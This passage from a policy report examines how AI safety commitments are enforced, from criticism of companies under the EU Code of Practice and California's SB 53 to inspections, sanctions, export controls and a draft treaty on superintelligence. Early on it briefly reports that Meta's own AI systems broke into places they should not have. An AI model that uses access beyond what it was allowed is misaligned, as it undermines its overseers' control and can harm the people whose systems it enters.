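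Europe's Code of Practice seems to offer a natural comparison, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. If joining a formal scheme protects a company from criticism, the companies that signed should have faced milder criticism.

There is little sign that the law has weakened informal pressure on AI developers. KQED notes that the Future of Life Institute criticised both Meta and the three full signatories over their promises to pause. Meta's overall grade was lower than theirs, but it had been lower before, and xAI got an F despite signing the safety chapter. The grades match the companies' general safety records more closely than their signatures. In July, the experts who accused OpenAI of ignoring its thresholds quoted the Preparedness Framework rather than the European code.

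Companies also chose whether to sign, and those with stronger safety programmes had less to lose by signing. Meta disclosed that its own systems had broken into places they should not have. This might have allowed a better test, but Meta's incident may have been much less serious than OpenAI's, and no study appears to have compared how critics, customers or staff reacted to the two companies.

### Evidence that could settle the question

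Two cases involving one company can't show how the law affected informal pressure in general. OpenAI is the most famous AI developer, so it attracts criticism that a less visible company would escape. Models became much more capable between February and November 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face would have caused an outcry under any law. Staff, rivals, journalists and officials were all pressing OpenAI at once. California's law covers every large developer, including those based elsewhere that do business in the state, so there is no similar group of companies outside the law for comparison.

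Developers just below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold are the closest thing to a control group. Researchers could score each version of every company's safety framework for how specific its promises are, then check whether promises became vaguer as companies crossed the threshold. Few companies are close to it, so the results would be suggestive at best. It would be easier to compare a single company's legal and voluntary documents, promise by promise. If promises disappear only from the legal document, the reason is probably legal risk, whereas competition is more plausible if they disappear from both.

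An experiment could directly test how business customers and AI engineers react when a company skips a safety test. Researchers would describe the same skipped test to everyone but randomly vary whether the company had broken a voluntary promise, broken a law, or broken a law and paid a fine. They would then ask customers whether they would buy from the company and engineers whether they would work there. To reliably detect a difference of five percentage points, the researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version, which is feasible for customers but difficult for engineers.

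Companies already hold some of the best data in their records of contract renewals and rejected job offers. The news on 21 July was of an accident, without an official accusation, while the news on 16 November was mainly that a state had accused OpenAI of breaking the law. If customers who stayed after the first announcement left after the second, that would suggest the accusation reinforced informal pressure, though the disclosure of 80 incidents on the same day would make its effect harder to isolate. If the case ends in a payment, the same records would show whether those customers came back afterward.

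## What could enforce an AI agreement between states?

California can sue OpenAI because the company has to obey Californian law. No equivalent prosecutor can take a government to court for breaking a promise about AI. Other governments must decide for themselves whether it broke the promise and how to respond. So far, governments have made very few enforceable promises to one another about AI.

### What states have agreed

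The broadest promises come from a series of AI summits. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, endorsed by the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. A year later, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. These texts set goals but include no procedure for deciding whether a country has met them.

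The military declarations are more specific. The US-led Political Declaration asks states to keep military AI within a responsible chain of human command and to be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. China and Russia have not endorsed it. Dawn reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending the 2026 REAIM summit on military AI signed up there to its 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. According to RSIS, the United States, China or both supported each of the two earlier REAIM documents, and it is unclear whether there will be another summit. Peer pressure among the remaining members can hardly restrain the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI.

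The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It would require parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States and Britain. Only the EU has ratified it, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

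Even if the convention took effect, breaking it would carry no international penalty. Its members would hold a conference to interpret the text and monitor progress, but the conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. Portfolio describes the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments already gain some reputation by signing it, although they have not yet had to change their own rules. Signing does oblige them not to defeat the convention's purpose.

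In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the effect of the Council of Europe's AI convention. Each government can choose how to deal with companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on its AI Act. A developer could therefore face a large fine under EU law for conduct the convention covers, but a government would not be fined for ignoring the convention.

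### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the current trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

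Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

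This leaves much room for disagreement. Keeping a person involved could mean that a commander must approve every strike, or that a commander approves a whole campaign and software chooses each target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more operations, but it is harder to say what would break it.

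### An accusation without a rule

The United States and China had no agreed rule on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, when three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing it on an "industrial scale" on 8 September 2026. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

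The agencies gave more detail than earlier accusers had. They said the companies had been copying American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", by sending requests through several routes and buying premium subscriptions in bulk to share among their developers. They said this broke American AI companies' terms of use, but China had made no promise to the United States about distillation. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) carries an Associated Press report on the advisory.

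China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was groundless and had no legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American firms had themselves distilled Chinese models. It also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry warned of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. The ministry also said it was willing to hold talks.

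The American and Chinese governments could each convince their own audience because they disagreed about the rule as well as the facts. Proof of every bulk subscription would have shown that someone broke a contract, but not that a state wrongs another when its companies distill a rival's model. A tribunal could not have helped much without a rule to apply. Two weeks later, Trump hosted Xi in Washington and they agreed to continue the AI dialogue, so the accusation did not prevent cooperation. There is also no public sign that it changed what the Chinese companies did.

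The advisory may have been more useful as a warning to American companies. It recommended defences, and a developer that recognises a suspicious customer can close the account without asking any government. The developer, as the injured party, can then enforce the rule itself, but only because it controls something the other side wants.

### What one state can withhold from another

When a state breaks a binding promise to another, international law allows the injured state to suspend some of its own obligations to the offender. The UN's International Law Commission set out the usual limits in 2001. The response must be proportionate to the injury and aim to restore compliance. It should be reversible as far as possible, and it may not involve force.

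When a state breaks a non-binding agreement, other governments can still respond with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as refusing to license an export. Most responses to a breach of an AI agreement would be of this type, because most AI agreements are not binding.

| Measure | Who else bears the cost | How soon it hurts | How easily the sender can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop selling advanced chips | Chip makers and their investors | Months or years, since installed chips keep working | A licence takes little time, but the buyer may have found another supplier |
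| Cut off rented computing power | Data-centre owners | Almost at once | Easily |
| Exclude AI products from the market | Businesses that use them | Quickly for online services, slowly for downloaded models | Fairly easily, though customers may have moved on |
| Restrict investment | Investors | Years, if it covers only new money | Easily for future investment |
| Match the other side's breach | Everyone the rule protected | It depends on the breach | Only if neither side has gained something it cannot give back |

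The judgements in this table are rough, and the evidence is best for chip restrictions. When the United States began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. The US government later allowed sales again. By November 2026 China could buy the more powerful H200 under licence, but Bessent said that few orders were coming in as Chinese companies tried to build their own chips. When a restriction pushes a country to replace a product, later threats to withhold that product are less effective.

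On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with this competition. If so, China's access to chips would not depend on whether it kept its word.

Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* (1966) explains that a threat to punish someone for taking a step works only if stopping will spare them the punishment. Suppose full access to American chips is worth 50 to China and existing controls already withhold four fifths of that value. A threat to withhold the rest puts only 10 at stake. An offer to restore full access in return for compliance would put all 50 at stake, but it would also give a military rival far more computing power, so American officials would be reluctant to make it.

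Many American businesses use Chinese models because they are cheap and efficient, so excluding these models from the American market would hurt some of those businesses. It would also have little effect on models they had already downloaded. Limits on investment work even more slowly. A rule in force since January 2025 bars American investors from funding Chinese companies building models that need more than 10^25 computing operations to train, but it does not apply to earlier investments.

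China can retaliate too. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Negotiators reached a truce in Kuala Lumpur that October, and both governments suspended the new measures for a year. Global Times reported that in September 2026 they discussed extending the truce. Neither side could impose a large loss without suffering one. This limited the dispute, but it would also make either side hesitate to punish a breach of an AI agreement.

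A state does not need a large economy to answer a breach in kind. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and stopped providing data on its forces. The United States withheld its own data in return and revoked visas for Russian inspectors, while both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Each government lost information about the other's forces, but neither had to build more weapons to protest. Under an AI agreement, states could likewise withhold test results from a state that stopped sharing its own, but answering a dangerous training run with another would defeat the agreement's purpose.

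### Why AI is a poor fit for trade penalties

Arbitrators could estimate the harm from Europe's banana rules, which grew each year and largely stopped once the rules changed. In such a case, a penalty equal to the harm can at least be calculated, and nobody expects a disputed tariff to destroy the country that would collect the penalty.

Some breaches of an AI agreement would cause measurable harm. If a country unfairly excluded foreign AI services, for example, the companies that make them could estimate their lost sales. But a reckless training run may do no harm only because its developer was lucky. A penalty equal to the actual harm would then be zero, even though the run might have put everyone in danger.

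If a training run ended in catastrophe, no penalty could equal the harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) similarly argues that making companies pay after an accident gives them too little reason to take care when the damage could exceed everything they own. Rules that apply before any accident can work better.

Suppose a training run is worth $20 billion to a country and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Its expected harm is $100 billion, so it should not go ahead. But if other states could penalise the country only after the damage occurred, and by at most $500 billion, the expected penalty would be $5 billion. That is less than the run is worth, so the country would start it. If they instead penalised the run itself, and had a 50% chance of discovering it, any penalty above $40 billion would deter the country.

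WTO retaliation can take years. Penalties that slow could come too late for AI, because a developer can train a leading model in months and no government can recall every copy once the weights spread. Tariffs are also public, because customs officers have to collect them from importers, while a military laboratory can keep a training run secret, so other states may not know there is anything to complain about.

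### Penalising a refused inspection

A state could instead lose benefits for violations that come before the danger, such as hiding a large cluster of chips, failing to report a training run or turning inspectors away. Inspectors can establish these violations without agreeing on how dangerous a model is, and the state still has time to correct them.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to detect unreported training. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights they were working on, developers would keep an account of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the two matched. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build a cluster outside the system. If a hidden run used one chip in every hundred, inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that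 was used in the run. They would still need accurate records from those chips and access to the buildings that house them.

The penalty for refusing inspectors access must be high enough that a guilty government can't use refusal to escape the penalty for secret training. Suppose inspectors would find a hidden training run 80% of the time, and the government would face a penalty of 50 if they did. Letting them in carries an expected penalty of 40, so a guilty government will refuse unless the penalty for refusing is higher than that.

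Innocent governments may also refuse inspections, to protect military secrets. If one government in ten has a hidden training run and always refuses, and a fifth of the innocent ones refuse too, only about 36% of refusals conceal a run. If inspectors let governments cover up unrelated secrets, and the share of innocent governments that refuse falls to 5%, then 69% of refusals conceal a run. Because a refusal never quite proves that a government is hiding a run, there is good reason to penalise the refusal itself and to lift the penalty as soon as inspectors get in.

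The record of nuclear inspections suggests that an AI agreement would be hard to enforce. In 1993 North Korea refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect two sites that might have revealed how much plutonium it had made. The agency reported the refusal to the UN Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The UN first imposed major sanctions over the nuclear programme in 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of another member, but in more than 25 years none has done so, probably because the request amounts to a public accusation.

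The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to prevent a Security Council veto from blocking the return of sanctions. A party that complained of serious non-compliance could restore earlier UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. The rule resembles the WTO's, under which a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. Britain, France and Germany used the Iran procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, but they refused to recognise them, and the procedure could not make them comply.

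### Grey lists and black lists

Some penalties depend on banks and investors more than on governments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its recommendations are not a treaty. Officials from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with serious gaps usually gets a year to make progress. If it does not, the FATF can put it on a "grey list" and monitor it against an agreed plan with deadlines.

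A separate "black list" covers the most serious cases, which in late 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF calls on governments to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, such as restricting financial dealings. It does not ask for countermeasures against countries on the grey list, but banks may still avoid those countries because extra customer checks are expensive and a mistake can lead to a fine from the bank's own regulator.

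Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017. They estimated that gray-listing reduced the foreign capital coming into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Countries are listed because their financial systems have problems, so investors might have left anyway. Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose among many economic and political controls, but a comparison like this cannot fully rule that out.

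Other studies found smaller effects. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. It found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Robert Kudrle, 2009) covered an earlier period and also included lists from other bodies. It found no substantial and consistent effect on bank investment.

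The evidence that governments respond to being listed is better. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) found that listed countries were more likely to pass laws against terrorist financing that met the FATF's standards. Morse argues that market pressure is an important reason, which would make the list a case of reinforcement, in which an official finding leads others to impose larger informal costs. However, passing a law is easier than enforcing it. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that practice lagged well behind.

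Rich countries can be grey-listed too. Monaco joined the grey list in June 2024 and was still trying to leave it in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026). The largest powers have fared better. In 2016 FATF assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never listed it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members did not agree to list it.

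An AI version would need private companies with a similar reason to care. Chip makers, cloud providers and insurers could charge more, or demand more checks, when a customer came from a country whose oversight had failed a review. That might influence a country that rents computing power from abroad. It would have much less effect on one that makes its own chips and finances its own developers.

### Certifying countries

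*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) builds on this approach by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. It would check whether a country's laws and regulators met agreed safety standards. The country would still license and inspect its own developers, so the organisation would not need to examine every model.

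Two trade measures would make certification valuable. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to export chips and other specialised inputs to those countries. In Cooter's terms, a country's costs would jump at the line between compliance and non-compliance, so the penalty would be a deterrent and could not easily be mistaken for a price.

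American aviation rules provide a smaller working example. The Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines properly. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, after which Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its laws and regained the top rating in September 2023. The downgrade penalized Mexican airlines for their government's failure, which gave them good reason to press for reform.

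The import ban is the weakest part of the proposal. Companies now use AI to write software, design products and answer customers, so almost any import could have an uncertified model somewhere in its supply chain. Members would hesitate to block so much trade, and the uncertified country would know it. A narrower ban on selling AI services directly would be much more believable. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could pass every review and still run a dangerous project in a military laboratory.

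### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, published a draft treaty with stronger penalties in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify.

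Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. An undeclared cluster of that size would therefore breach the agreement even if no one had trained anything on it. The limit is low because better methods can get more out of the same chips, and members could revise it as methods improved.

If members had credible evidence that any country, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, they could take "protective actions". Except in an emergency, they would first have to try milder measures such as trade restrictions, freezing assets, refusing visas or appealing to the Security Council. After that they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or use military force to destroy the facility. They would have to limit harm to others and state what would make them stop.

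These penalties do not depend on how much harm has occurred, and no country could pay to continue. They are a much better fit than WTO retaliation for the danger that Scher and colleagues describe. But attacking another country's data centre raises a serious legal problem, since the UN Charter prohibits force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A treaty among some countries could not remove that protection from a country that refused to join.

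### Defiance and escalation

Other states may be unable to punish the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because both can veto Security Council action, withstand most economic pressure and retaliate. Sanctions have often failed against weaker targets too. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of 204 episodes at least partly successful. Robert Pape re-examined 115 of their earlier cases in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five as successes.

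Whether a penalty can enforce an AI agreement depends partly on what it has to achieve. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions worked about half the time when the demand was modest. Letting inspectors into one building is a modest demand compared with giving up a lead in AI. An agreement between two great powers only has to make secret cheating look worse than continued restraint; it need not let either defeat the other. This is possible if each believes that the other would detect cheating and resume its own programme. As in the repeated game, the threat to end cooperation works only while both value that cooperation. A government that expected a permanent advantage from one secret training run might not care if cooperation ended afterwards.

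Enforcement could also start a war. Inspectors might mistake a legitimate data centre for a forbidden one, or a government might use an alleged breach as an excuse to attack a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this danger exists even without a treaty. They expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres, and they hope that fear of sabotage will keep every state cautious.

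If they are right, a treaty could make conflict less likely by setting out inspections and milder steps before anyone resorts to sabotage, but it could also make an attack easier to justify. The draft from Scher and colleagues includes conditions meant to prevent this, though each government would judge for itself whether an emergency allowed it to skip them. An agreement that went no further than suspending chip sales and shared data would be less frightening, but also less likely to stop a country that had decided to go ahead.

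No such agreement is close. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. The AI incident channel that he and Xi agreed to set up is a much smaller step, but quick warnings could make each government less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communications in a military crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If they wrote down which incidents each must report, and how soon, each could recognise the other's failure to warn as a breach without inspecting its laboratories. They have not announced any such list, or any penalty for failing to report.
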